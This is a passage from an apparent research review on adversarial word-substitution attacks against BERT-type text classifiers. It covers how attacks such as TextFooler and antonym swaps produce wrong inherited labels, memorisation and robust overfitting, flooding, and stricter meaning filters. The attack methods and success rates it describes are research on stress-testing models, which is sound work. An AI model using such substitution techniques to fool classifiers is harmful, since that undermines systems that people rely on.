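Pre-training probably helps too. A model that has processed billions of words has already seen how people use "enthusiastic", and a few hundred mislabelled reviews have to outweigh that evidence. None of the experiments above included a network without pre-training, so they don't measure this protection. It certainly varies between models. Qwen2 lost far more accuracy than GPT-2 at every level of flipped labels, although it is four times as large and started out more accurate. The researchers had adjusted all of GPT-2's weights but only small added modules in Qwen2. However, when they trained GPT-2 the second way with 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy was about the same (73.9%, compared with 75.5% when they adjusted all its weights).

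Tests with substitution errors on large language models are harder to find, and some recent work does not address the question. For instance, the attack in *From Insight to Exploit* targets language models that classify from instructions alone.

### Learning to ignore changes that matter

When a word substitution changes a text's meaning, the wrong label is always the one inherited from the original text, whereas random label errors can go in any direction. The "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" reviews, for example, differ in one decisive word but are both labelled "negative". A classifier can fit many such pairs most easily by giving less weight to single words. It then keeps its answer when the meaning is reversed, whereas training on adversarial examples was supposed to cure the opposite fault of changing the answer when the meaning stays the same.

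A classifier can get much worse on a small share of ordinary reviews with little change in its overall accuracy on clean text. Suppose that 1% of ordinary test reviews depend on a single word, and that the classifier's accuracy on those reviews falls from 80% to 40%. Its overall accuracy then falls by 0.4 points, no more than the small losses that Guo and colleagues considered harmless.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured the effect. It calls an adversarial example "fickle" if the classifier changes its answer when the true label stays the same, and "obstinate" if the classifier keeps its answer when the true label changes. Nearly all the attacks discussed so far search for fickle examples. To make obstinate ones, Chen and colleagues replaced a single word with its antonym from WordNet and counted the attack as a success if the classifier kept its answer.

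Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa for 15 passes over the training data with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms at each training step and keeps the label. The synonyms were near neighbours in GloVe word embeddings. The tasks were MNLI and QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. On both tasks, replacing a word with an antonym is likely to change the true label. They left out the classes for which it usually would not, such as pairs of unrelated sentences.

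SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6% on MNLI and from 21.2% to 4.8% on QQP. The table shows how much it reduced accuracy on ordinary text, and includes classifiers trained with Yoo and Qi's A2T for comparison.

| Classifier and task | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, SAFER | Antonym attack success, ordinary | Antonym attack success, A2T | Antonym attack success, SAFER |
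|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 84.0% | 83.8% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 87.7% | 86.2% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| BERT, QQP | 90.8% | 90.9% | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 91.2% | 91.3% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

In three of the four rows, clean accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less, while the antonym attack's success rate rose by five to six points. In the fourth, RoBERTa on MNLI, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the attack's success rate rose by 11 points. The attack's success rate against BERT also rose on two other sentence-pair datasets, by 2 and 9 points.

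Even ordinary training leaves classifiers insensitive to some changes in meaning, and training on supposed synonyms makes this worse. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a BERT classifier judged two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems to be duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When an attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them, the classifier's confidence rose to 97.6%.

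Chen and colleagues point out that not every antonym changes the true label. Replacing "great" with "bad" in a sentence about the weather does not change the label if the rest of the sentence still invites everyone outdoors. The success rates are therefore too high in absolute terms, but the same flaw affects every row and column, so the increases are still informative. The effect also depends on the kind of change. Chen and colleagues also tested adding or removing a negation instead of substituting antonyms. With this change, SAFER made BERT more vulnerable on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI.

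It is harder to say how much of this comes from wrong labels. SAFER picks replacement words at random, without a search that would favour ones that reverse the meaning. Chen and colleagues do not mention counter-fitting, which pushes antonyms apart in the embeddings, so some of the "synonyms" may have been antonyms in texts that kept their old labels. But training on thousands of harmless swaps with correct labels could also make a classifier neglect single words.

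The A2T column suggests that the choice and number of replacements matter. A2T uses close synonyms, alters far fewer texts and trains on them for only a few passes. Chen and colleagues group it with SAFER as a method that makes classifiers more vulnerable to antonyms, but in their own figures antonym attacks became much less successful in one case and hardly changed in the other three. A2T also gave less protection against the synonym attack, which still succeeded 21.7% of the time against BERT on MNLI, about twice the rate with SAFER.

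Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between how far apart two texts seem to readers and how far apart they are on an automatic similarity score. This kind of training teaches a classifier to give the same answer for every text within a certain distance of the original, as measured by the score. Readers may find a harmless paraphrase with several changed words close to the original and an antonym swap far from it, but the score often ranks them the other way round. The classifier therefore also learns to give the same answer for some texts whose class has changed.

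Accuracy can fall even when the training set contains no wrong words. *CLINE* (2021) reports that FreeLB, the embedding-space method of Zhu and colleagues, raised BERT's accuracy on adversarial test sets by 3.2 points for IMDb and 7.5 for SNLI. On contrast sets, whose texts differ slightly from existing ones but have a different true label, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.8% to 87.7% for IMDb and from 73.0% to 71.4% for SNLI. RoBERTa lost only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the same contrast sets. Since FreeLB shifts word vectors and never inserts a real word, the drop probably comes from training the model to keep its answer the same under those shifts, although some shifts may also have crossed a class boundary, which nobody can check.

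Insensitivity to single words also distorts the attack success rate, which falls whenever a classifier keeps its answer, whether the new word is a synonym or reverses the meaning. This may explain some of the improvement that Hauser and colleagues achieved against TextFooler. Yoo and Qi suspect the same distortion in their comparison of ordinary classifiers. Their A2T-MLM attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT on all four datasets, and they suggest this is because RoBERTa, the better classifier, was more often right about texts whose meaning had changed.

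Chen and colleagues propose training on both kinds of change at once. Their method, Balanced Adversarial Training, adds a term to the loss that pulls the network's internal vector for a text towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. With the better of two variants, the success rate of the antonym attack on BERT for MNLI fell from 57.5% to 34.3%, and clean accuracy was 84.7%, slightly above that of ordinary training. The synonym attack still succeeded on 25.7% of the texts, compared with 10.6% after SAFER, so the method loses part of the protection against synonyms. It also needs an automatic way to make texts whose true label has changed, so Chen and colleagues tested it only on pairs of sentences, where replacing a word with its antonym is more likely to change the label.

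## Memorisation and robust overfitting in text classifiers

A classifier can memorise wrong labels and still do well on ordinary text, so a small loss in clean accuracy does not show whether it memorised them. Researchers test for memorisation by tracking a classifier's predictions on the mislabelled examples during training. They have done this for BERT with deliberately wrong labels, and for image networks under attack. There is less evidence on text classifiers under attack, and it comes from embedding-space perturbations, which change no words.

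### How BERT treats random label errors

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT for named entity recognition after making up to half of the training labels wrong at random. In this task, the model marks the words in a news text that name a person, place or organisation, so each label applies to a single word rather than to a whole text as in sentiment classification. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

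Training went through three phases. In the fitting phase, scores on the training and validation data rose quickly as BERT learned patterns that many examples share. In what Tänzer and colleagues call the settling phase, both scores stayed flat for several passes over the data. During this phase, BERT predicted the true class of the mislabelled words despite their wrong labels, so it did worse than random guessing on those words when scored against their training labels. In the last phase, memorisation, the training score climbed again and the validation score fell. The training score rose in steps, which suggests that learning one wrong label did not help BERT learn the next, and that it improved only by seeing the same examples repeatedly.

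When training stopped in the settling phase, the label errors barely affected BERT. With 30% of the labels wrong, its validation score was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. More noise made the settling phase shorter. Without noise, BERT did not overfit, however long it trained. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later models of the same type, went through the same phases.

Pre-training accounts for most of this resistance. A network with BERT's architecture but random starting weights scored lower and had no settling phase. Results for whole-text classification are consistent with this. In *Context-based Virtual Adversarial Training for Text Classification with Noisy Labels* (Lee, Kim and Seo, 2022), the accuracy of a small convolutional network with only its word vectors pre-trained fell from 92.3% to 59.9% on AG News when 70% of the labels were wrong. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu,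 Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), BERT lost only about 10% on the same dataset with the same share of wrong labels. Both groups used a validation set with wrong labels to decide when to stop training.

Even with 70% of the labels wrong, the true class stays the most common label because the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong classes. The true class keeps 30% of the labels, and each wrong class gets 23.3%.

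A model can memorise wrong labels and still do well on new examples. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen those answers in training. They later memorised the wrong answers almost perfectly, and at the end of training they still solved new sums almost perfectly. Sentiment lacks the exact rules of arithmetic, so a text classifier may not separate memorisation from generalisation as cleanly.

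### Errors that follow the text

Wrong labels from word substitution cluster around the words that attacks insert, so they are not random. The nearest equivalent in research on label noise is label error that depends on the content of the text.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tested this kind of error on news in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages. The labels came from word lists, and one rule assigned the class "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital, so a health report that mentioned Nairobi could be mislabelled. The rules mislabelled 50% of the Hausa training texts and 33% of the Yorùbá ones. On Hausa, accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels, a far larger loss than random errors in 70% of labels caused on AG News.

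The losses on individual training texts suggest why. When training stopped, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues used each text's loss to guess whether its label was wrong. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a mislabelled text has a higher loss than a correctly labelled one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With random label errors, the area easily exceeded 0.9 because BERT had learned the right labels but not yet the wrong ones. With errors from word lists, it was much lower, which means BERT was fitting right and wrong labels at similar speeds.

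Some of the difference between the Hausa and AG News results may come from the data and the model. The Hausa training set contained 2,045 texts averaging ten words, while the AG News set contained 108,000 texts averaging 44 words. The Hausa experiments also used a multilingual BERT.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, removed that weakness by collecting six sets of real, imperfect labels for the same 5,885 English news sentences. For each set, they also simulated random errors that confused the same classes about equally often. They then fine-tuned a large multilingual RoBERTa model to recognise names, which reached an F1 score of 94.0 with clean labels.

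| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | F1, real errors | F1, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, best available answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching with a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Rules and older models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

Real errors reduced performance more than simulated ones in five of the six cases, even though the simulated sets contained slightly more errors. The top row is the most relevant here, because its error rate of 5.5% lies within the range estimated for training sets that mix original and altered reviews. At that rate, real errors lowered performance by 4.2 points and simulated ones by 0.3. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that the model memorised real errors immediately and simulated ones only after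 a delay. The model usually mislabelled names in the test that had a wrong label in the training set, but it got such names right when there were few simulated errors.

Substitution errors probably lie between these two kinds. If an attack puts the same rare word into dozens of mislabelled reviews, BERT would probably learn the false association described earlier during the fitting phase, as a wrong rule rather than through memorisation in the strict sense. If "enthusiastic" occurs in only one mislabelled review, BERT will probably ignore the label at first and memorise it only in long training. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare class before it predicted that class. This threshold concerns classes, not words, but it suggests that a handful of errors with the same word would have little effect early on.

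In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), Islam, Kristiadi and Milani created label errors by altering images and tables, much as word substitution alters text, and having a group of classifiers label the results. For example, noise added to a handwritten 5 can close its gaps until it looks like an 8. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed on some of the resulting datasets but coped with similar rates of errors from unreliable labellers. Islam and colleagues conclude that the structure of the noise matters as well as its rate. The parallel with word substitution is incomplete, because their classifiers labelled the altered inputs, whereas a text with substituted words inherits the label of the original.

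### When to stop training

Early stopping means ending training when performance on a validation set peaks. For random label errors, it works well and takes little compute. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues compared it with four methods designed for noisy labels, and the best of these beat it by less than 4% on random errors and less than 1.5% on errors from word lists. The exact stopping point matters little for BERT, since the settling phase lasts several passes through the training data.

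The validation set may itself contain wrong labels, as long as they are random. Suppose that a two-class validation set has a share *e* of flipped labels and that the classifier's true accuracy is *a*. If the flips are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

When 20% of the labels are flipped, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 71%. The better classifier still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

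Early stopping can select the worse classifier when altered validation texts inherit labels that no longer fit them. A classifier that has learned to treat "enthusiastic" as a negative word will predict these wrong labels, and so it scores higher than one that classifies the texts correctly. Developers can avoid this by validating on original texts only, but that will not undo a wrong rule that the classifier learned in the first pass of training.

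Most of the word-substitution experiments on clean accuracy were short. Yoo and Qi, for example, trained for only four passes over the data. If BERT reacts to isolated wrong labels as it did in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, many of those runs may have ended before memorisation began, which would help explain why clean accuracy fell only slightly.

### Image networks trained on random labels

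Adversarial training makes memorisation harder because the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each example. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether image networks can still memorise under this training. The researchers replaced all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so the networks could fit them only by memorising individual images. During training, an attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

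They used two methods. PGD-AT follows the standard objective and minimises the loss on the altered image with the original label. TRADES minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where f(x) stands for the predicted probabilities, β sets the balance between the two terms, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The label appears only in the first term, which concerns the unaltered image. The second term asks the network to give the altered image the same answer.

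With true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack. With random labels, TRADES again reached nearly 100%, but PGD-AT failed to learn. Large networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise a random label for every image and its perturbed versions, but not every training method achieves this. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation, which are standard ways of limiting overfitting, did little to stop TRADES from memorising the labels.

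Dong, Xu and colleagues traced PGD-AT's failure to unstable gradients. The gradient is the direction in which each training step adjusts the weights. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two nearby settings of the weights, J is the loss under attack and L the ordinary loss, then

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

where ε is the size of the allowed perturbation and K limits how fast the gradient changes between nearby images. The extra term does not shrink as the two settings move closer together, so the gradient under attack can jump after a tiny step. When Dong, Xu and colleagues began with the ordinary loss and gradually replaced it with the loss under attack, PGD-AT memorised the random labels too.

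In a second set of experiments, they kept the true labels and observed robust overfitting. A standard network trained with PGD-AT reached 52.6% accuracy under attack at its best point but only 44.9% after 200 epochs. Over the same period, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels. They argue that some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so demanding complete certainty about altered versions of them amounts to giving them a wrong label. In their experiments, robust overfitting did not occur when the allowed perturbation was small, and two networks trained separately found the same images difficult. The rank correlation between the two networks' losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. But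 images that are correctly labelled and hard to learn would also be difficult for both networks, as they were in Lee and Chung's experiments, so the correlation does not show that the labels are wrong. Adding a penalty for straying from an average of the network's own earlier predictions reduced the fall in robust accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.0, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Rising loss in BERT-type classifiers under attack

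Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same effect in text classifiers. They trained BERT and DeBERTa-v3, a more recent relative, on AG News and SST-2, a two-class set of film-review phrases averaging 17 words. They used three training methods that perturb embeddings: FreeLB, described earlier, TAVAT and InfoBERT. TAVAT fits the perturbation to each word and reuses the perturbation it has accumulated for that word. InfoBERT adds terms to the loss that favour stable features over noisy ones.

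They tested with projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts the word vectors in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss. They chose it over attacks such as TextFooler because those combine many separate strategies, so results for one might not hold for another.

On SST-2, BERT's training loss under attack fell to almost zero within a few epochs for all three methods. Its test loss under attack began rising early in training and kept rising over 100 epochs. In the image experiments the network first improved for many epochs, but with BERT there was hardly a good point to stop training. Zhu and Rao found similar curves with DeBERTa and on AG News.

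The loss can rise without the classifier making more mistakes. If the probability of the correct class falls from 20% to 2% on an attacked text, the loss goes from 1.6 to 3.9, but the classifier is wrong both times. Part of the rise may therefore come from growing confidence in wrong answers.

Zhu and Rao then attacked the training texts again. PGD starts from a random point near the text, so the new perturbations differed from those used in training. Classifiers trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still had a low loss and close to 100% accuracy. Only InfoBERT's loss rose slowly, and it stayed below 0.8. The classifiers were thus much more robust around the texts they had trained on than around new ones, which Zhu and Rao interpret as memorisation. When the attack ran for more than the ten steps used in training, performance fell sharply even on the training texts.

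The usual remedies for overfitting did not help. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the test loss under attack at rates from 0.1 to 0.4, but the loss still rose during training, and accuracy under attack fell as the rate increased. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9 the loss fell during training, but it remained high and accuracy stayed low. Zhu and Rao also tried weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights, at strengths from 0.01 to 100. The loss rose over time at every strength. Small values had little effect on accuracy under attack, and large ones reduced it.

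### Flooding

*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) introduced flooding as a more direct way to control the training loss. Dropout and weight decay only make a low loss harder to reach, and a large network may reach it anyway. Flooding sets a floor, the flood level *b*, and replaces the ordinary loss J₀ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b$$

Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above the floor, where J equals J₀. Below the floor, the gradient changes sign, so the next step raises the loss. With b = 0.1, an ordinary loss of 0.5 is unchanged by the floor, but a loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16. The loss eventually hovers around 0.1.

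The classifier then cannot fit every text perfectly, since that would require a loss near zero. In a batch of 32 texts, an average loss of 0.1 adds up to 3.2. If the classifier fits 31 of the texts perfectly, it can give the assigned label of the remaining text a probability of only 4%. If that text is mislabelled, the classifier does not have to fit the wrong label.

The right floor depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose that a share *p* of the labels in a two-class set is wrong and that the classifier knows every true class but cannot tell which labels are wrong. The lowest average loss it can reach without memorising is

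$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.35 if 11% of labels are wrong, as estimated for an evenly mixed set of short reviews, 0.16 for 3.7% and 0.10 for 2%. A floor of 0.1 would therefore suit a set with few errors, such as one with TextFooler's texts, but with 11% wrong labels the classifier would still be pushed to memorise many of them. Flooding also acts on the average loss, so it cannot identify the wrong labels. A classifier could stay at the floor by fitting the errors and being slightly unsure about everything else.

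In Zhu and Rao's experiments, flooding at a level of 0.1 stopped the rise in test loss under attack for all three training methods and improved accuracy under PGD. When they varied the level from 0 to 0.5 for FreeLB on SST-2, test loss was lowest at 0.2. As expected with flooding, the classifiers no longer reached 100% accuracy on the training data as the level increased. Zhu and Rao did not check which training texts the classifiers no longer classified correctly.

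Against a real word-substitution attack the results were mixed. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

| Training method | SST-2 (BERT), clean | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News (DeBERTa), clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.97 | 7.00 | 93.10 | 12.60 |
| FreeLB | 92.32 | 8.94 | 95.20 | 26.00 |
| FreeLB with flooding | 92.66 | 11.93 | 94.70 | 26.60 |
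| TAVAT | 92.66 | 14.56 | 91.90 | 25.60 |
| TAVAT with flooding | 93.58 | 11.24 | 93.58 | 21.10 |
| InfoBERT | 92.32 | 6.31 | 93.90 | 27.50 |
| InfoBERT with flooding | 93.35 | 6.77 | 94.90 | 29.50 |

On both datasets, flooding helped with FreeLB and InfoBERT and hurt with TAVAT. Each figure comes from a single training run. The SST-2 test set has 872 texts, so the gain for FreeLB is 26 texts, the loss for TAVAT is 29, and the gain for InfoBERT is four. Differences of this size could easily change with another random seed. The AG News clean accuracy for TAVAT with flooding may be a mistake, since it is 93.58, the same as on SST-2, while every other AG News figure ends in a zero.

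Overfitting to embedding perturbations and vulnerability to TextFooler are therefore at least partly separate problems. Flooding solved the overfitting for all three methods, but TextFooler could still defeat even the best resulting BERT classifier on seven of every eight SST-2 phrases.

### Does flooding help without adversarial training?

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, report that flooding substantially improves robustness to adversarial word substitution. They fine-tuned BERT on unaltered texts only and then attacked it with TextFooler. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was 10.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 26.4% with flooding and 34.9% with their own version, Flooding-X. On AG News the figures were 20.5%, 38.8% and 42.4%. FreeLB reached only 15.4% on SST-2 and 32.3% on AG News, and it took about four times as long to train.

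Zhu and Rao could not reproduce the effect on SST-2. Accuracy under TextFooler was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1% with flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05, and 7.0% without flooding.

Chance probably does not fully explain why the two groups' results differ. Liu and colleagues searched for the best level in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result for each dataset, while Zhu and Rao tested only three levels. Liu and colleagues stress that a slight change in the level can make a large difference. If they chose the level on the same attacked texts that they used for the final figures, their result is too favourable. The baseline results also differ. FreeLB reached 15.4% in one paper and 8.9% in the other, with different numbers of attack steps during training and different test texts. Settling the matter would require rerunning both set-ups with several seeds.

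Flooding-X chooses the flood level automatically by checking whether a training step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. For a small step of size ε, the loss on the second batch changes by about −ε g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches. If g₁·g₂ is negative, fitting one batch raises the loss on the other, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. They set the flood level to the training loss just before that point. Their definition and one of their figure captions give opposite signs for overfitting, so anyone using the criterion should check the sign first.

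Their explanation of why flooding works has little to do with memorisation. Near the floor, training alternates between a step down and a step up. If both steps use the same loss function, the two together amount to

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2$$

where ε is the learning rate and g the gradient. The weights move towards regions where the gradient is small and the loss changes little when the weights do. Liu and colleagues argue that such flat regions make a classifier harder to attack. If they are right, an improvement from flooding does not prove that memorisation was the original problem.

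### Rival explanations

These results do not measure wrong labels. Zhu and Rao's training shifts word vectors, and nobody can check the true class of the perturbed input. Some perturbations may have crossed a class boundary, so that the classifiers memorised errors, but it is just as possible that every label was still correct and they memorised correct labels. The data show a gap between training and test texts but not its cause.

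Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that changing the input text, or adding altered data before training, made language models harder to attack, while perturbing embeddings mainly improved performance on ordinary data. Curves from embedding-space training may therefore differ from those produced when the perturbations are real words.

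A rival explanation is that the classifier adapts to a particular attack. Zhu and Rao's results support this to some extent, because accuracy on the training texts fell sharply when the attack took more steps than it had in training. Adaptation cannot be the full explanation, since attacks of the strength used in training still did much more damage on test texts than on training texts.

Another explanation concerns features that several classes share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, the 2025 image study, gives the example of wheels, which both cars and trucks have. Wheels help a network rule out frogs and horses, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, and a one-hot label penalises that. As the training loss gets small, the network reduces it further by relying less on shared features, and then it handles new images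 worse. On CIFAR-10, the study's measure of similarity between the features behind different classes fell from 25.6 at the network's best point to 9.0 at the end of training, while accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

In the same study, overfitting increased with perturbation size only up to 8 brightness levels. The drop from best to final accuracy under attack then shrank from 5.3 points at 8 levels to 4.6 at 12 and 3.2 at 16. Label noise alone does not easily explain this, because if larger perturbations produce more wrong labels, they should cause more overfitting. The study's explanation is that networks trained under very strong attacks never learn many shared features, so they have fewer to lose.

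This explanation does not work well for sentiment classification. A feature that positive and negative reviews share, such as the word "film", does not help to tell them apart, so a classifier loses nothing by ignoring it. Yet Zhu and Rao found robust overfitting on SST-2, which has only two classes. The explanation fits AG News better, because words about share prices occur in both business and technology reports and help to exclude sport. The study behind the explanation used a mathematical model with three classes and tested only image networks.

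Fine-tuning may also erase useful knowledge from pre-training. Zhu and Rao cite *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) for a method that encourages a model to retain what it learned in pre-training. If long adversarial training gradually overwrites that knowledge, the model would do worse on new texts even with correct labels.

Adversarial perturbations can even protect against wrong labels if the network is not trained to predict those labels for the perturbed texts. Lee and colleagues trained their convolutional network to give the same prediction before and after a small shift of its final internal vector, regardless of the label. This raised accuracy from 64.0% to 80.8% on SST-2 with 40% of the labels flipped, and from 59.9% to 88.9% on AG News with 70% wrong labels. The method penalises the network for treating a text differently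 from its near neighbours, which memorising requires. Word-substitution training usually does the opposite, because it trains the network to predict the original label for every altered text.

Newer defences still depend on labels. *S-GBT* (2026) is work on certified robustness, which seeks to prove that no allowed word replacement can change a classifier's answer. Such a proof is only as good as the list of allowed replacements. If the list allows "enthusiastic" to replace "amateurish", the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for praise and complaint.

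After Hauser and colleagues added texts generated by TextFooler, a word-level attack, to the Yelp training set, new TextFooler attacks succeeded slightly more often. The classifier may have memorised the added texts without becoming more resistant to new ones. But the same procedure made attacks much less successful on AG News, and the published figures do not include accuracy on the added texts.

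A direct test would be to train two classifiers on identical altered texts, one with labels inherited from the original texts and one with labels from readers, and follow both for many passes over the data. If wrong labels cause the overfitting, loss on new attacked texts should rise much less with the readers' labels. If adaptation to the attack causes it, the loss should rise about equally in both. Tracking the mislabelled texts separately would also show whether the classifier learns them early, by learning a wrong rule, or late, by memorising them one at a time.

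## Stricter meaning constraints and label filters

Removing texts with wrong inherited labels before training prevents the harm those labels would do, whether a classifier would have memorised the errors or learned a false rule from them. The obvious first step is to tighten the attacks' own similarity checks, which let many changes of meaning through.

### Thresholds set by human ratings

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* used crowd workers' judgments to set the thresholds for TextFooler-Adj, its stricter version of TextFooler. Workers first compared altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an older genetic attack averaged 2.70.

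They then showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.90, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. Keeping that minimum, they produced altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was the same. Even at 0.98, agreement among the workers was modest, with an average of 5.6 of the ten ratings for each text matching the most common answer.

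The table shows the ratings and the attack success rates on BERT classifiers, and what happened when the researchers removed one check from TextFooler-Adj.

| Dataset | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TextFooler-Adj | Success, TextFooler | Success, TextFooler-Adj | Success without word check | Success without sentence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
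| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDb about as often as the original TextFooler, although the sentence threshold was still 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders give high scores even to texts with badly chosen words. A more thorough search helped little under the same strict checks. On Rotten Tomatoes, the genetic attack's search method raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, with more than 160 times as many queries to the classifier.

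In one Rotten Tomatoes review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. TextFooler-Adj found no replacement that changed BERT's prediction for this review.

The workers rated meaning, though, and were not asked to choose the class. Replacing "amateurish" with "wooden" changes the meaning but keeps the label. The researchers point out that a substitution can also change the label while keeping the meaning, such as replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English.

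Retraining on altered texts did not significantly change the classifiers' robustness, even when the texts were cleaner. The researchers attacked each retrained classifier on 1,000 test reviews and averaged the results over five random seeds. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from training on TextFooler's texts. The appendix to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* suggests that Jin's team may have trained only one classifier on each training set and been lucky, because robustness varied a lot between seeds and even between passes over the data.

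The strict thresholds also discard far more correct labels than wrong ones. By the earlier estimate, TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews contain about 295 wrong labels. TextFooler-Adj produced only 825 texts from the same originals, so it lost at least 22 texts for every error it avoided. With an error rate of 10%, the top of the plausible range, the figure would still be nine. Filtering would lose far fewer correct labels per error with BAE, where an estimated 43% of the labels are wrong. Even discarding every BAE text would lose only 1.3 correct labels per error.

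### Good replacements below the threshold

Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds exclude replacements that people accept. They grouped the 400 replacements that their crowd workers had rated in context by similarity, in steps of 0.05, and calculated the share of each group with an average rating of at least 5 out of 7. The share rose strongly with both word and sentence similarity, so the scores are useful, but workers had also accepted some replacements that scored below the new thresholds.

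Part of this disagreement comes from different standards. Hauser and colleagues set their minimum rating at "somewhat agree", which is easier to reach than the "agree" required for TextFooler-Adj. The curves are also rough because dividing 400 replacements into as many as 20 groups leaves about 20 in each. The sentence thresholds are on different scales because Hauser and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, while TextFooler-Adj uses a BERT encoder trained on similarity ratings.

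The objection is stronger for label noise than Hauser and colleagues make it. They count a replacement as lost if people accept its meaning, but a training set can also use replacements that keep the label correct even though people would reject them as synonyms, such as "wooden" for "amateurish".

Hauser and colleagues also found a way to make TextFooler stricter with less computation. TextFooler's sentence check, like BAE's, compares each new text with the version from the previous step. They instead compared every version with the original text and tried several thresholds. The table gives the attack success rates against normally trained BERT classifiers.

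| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

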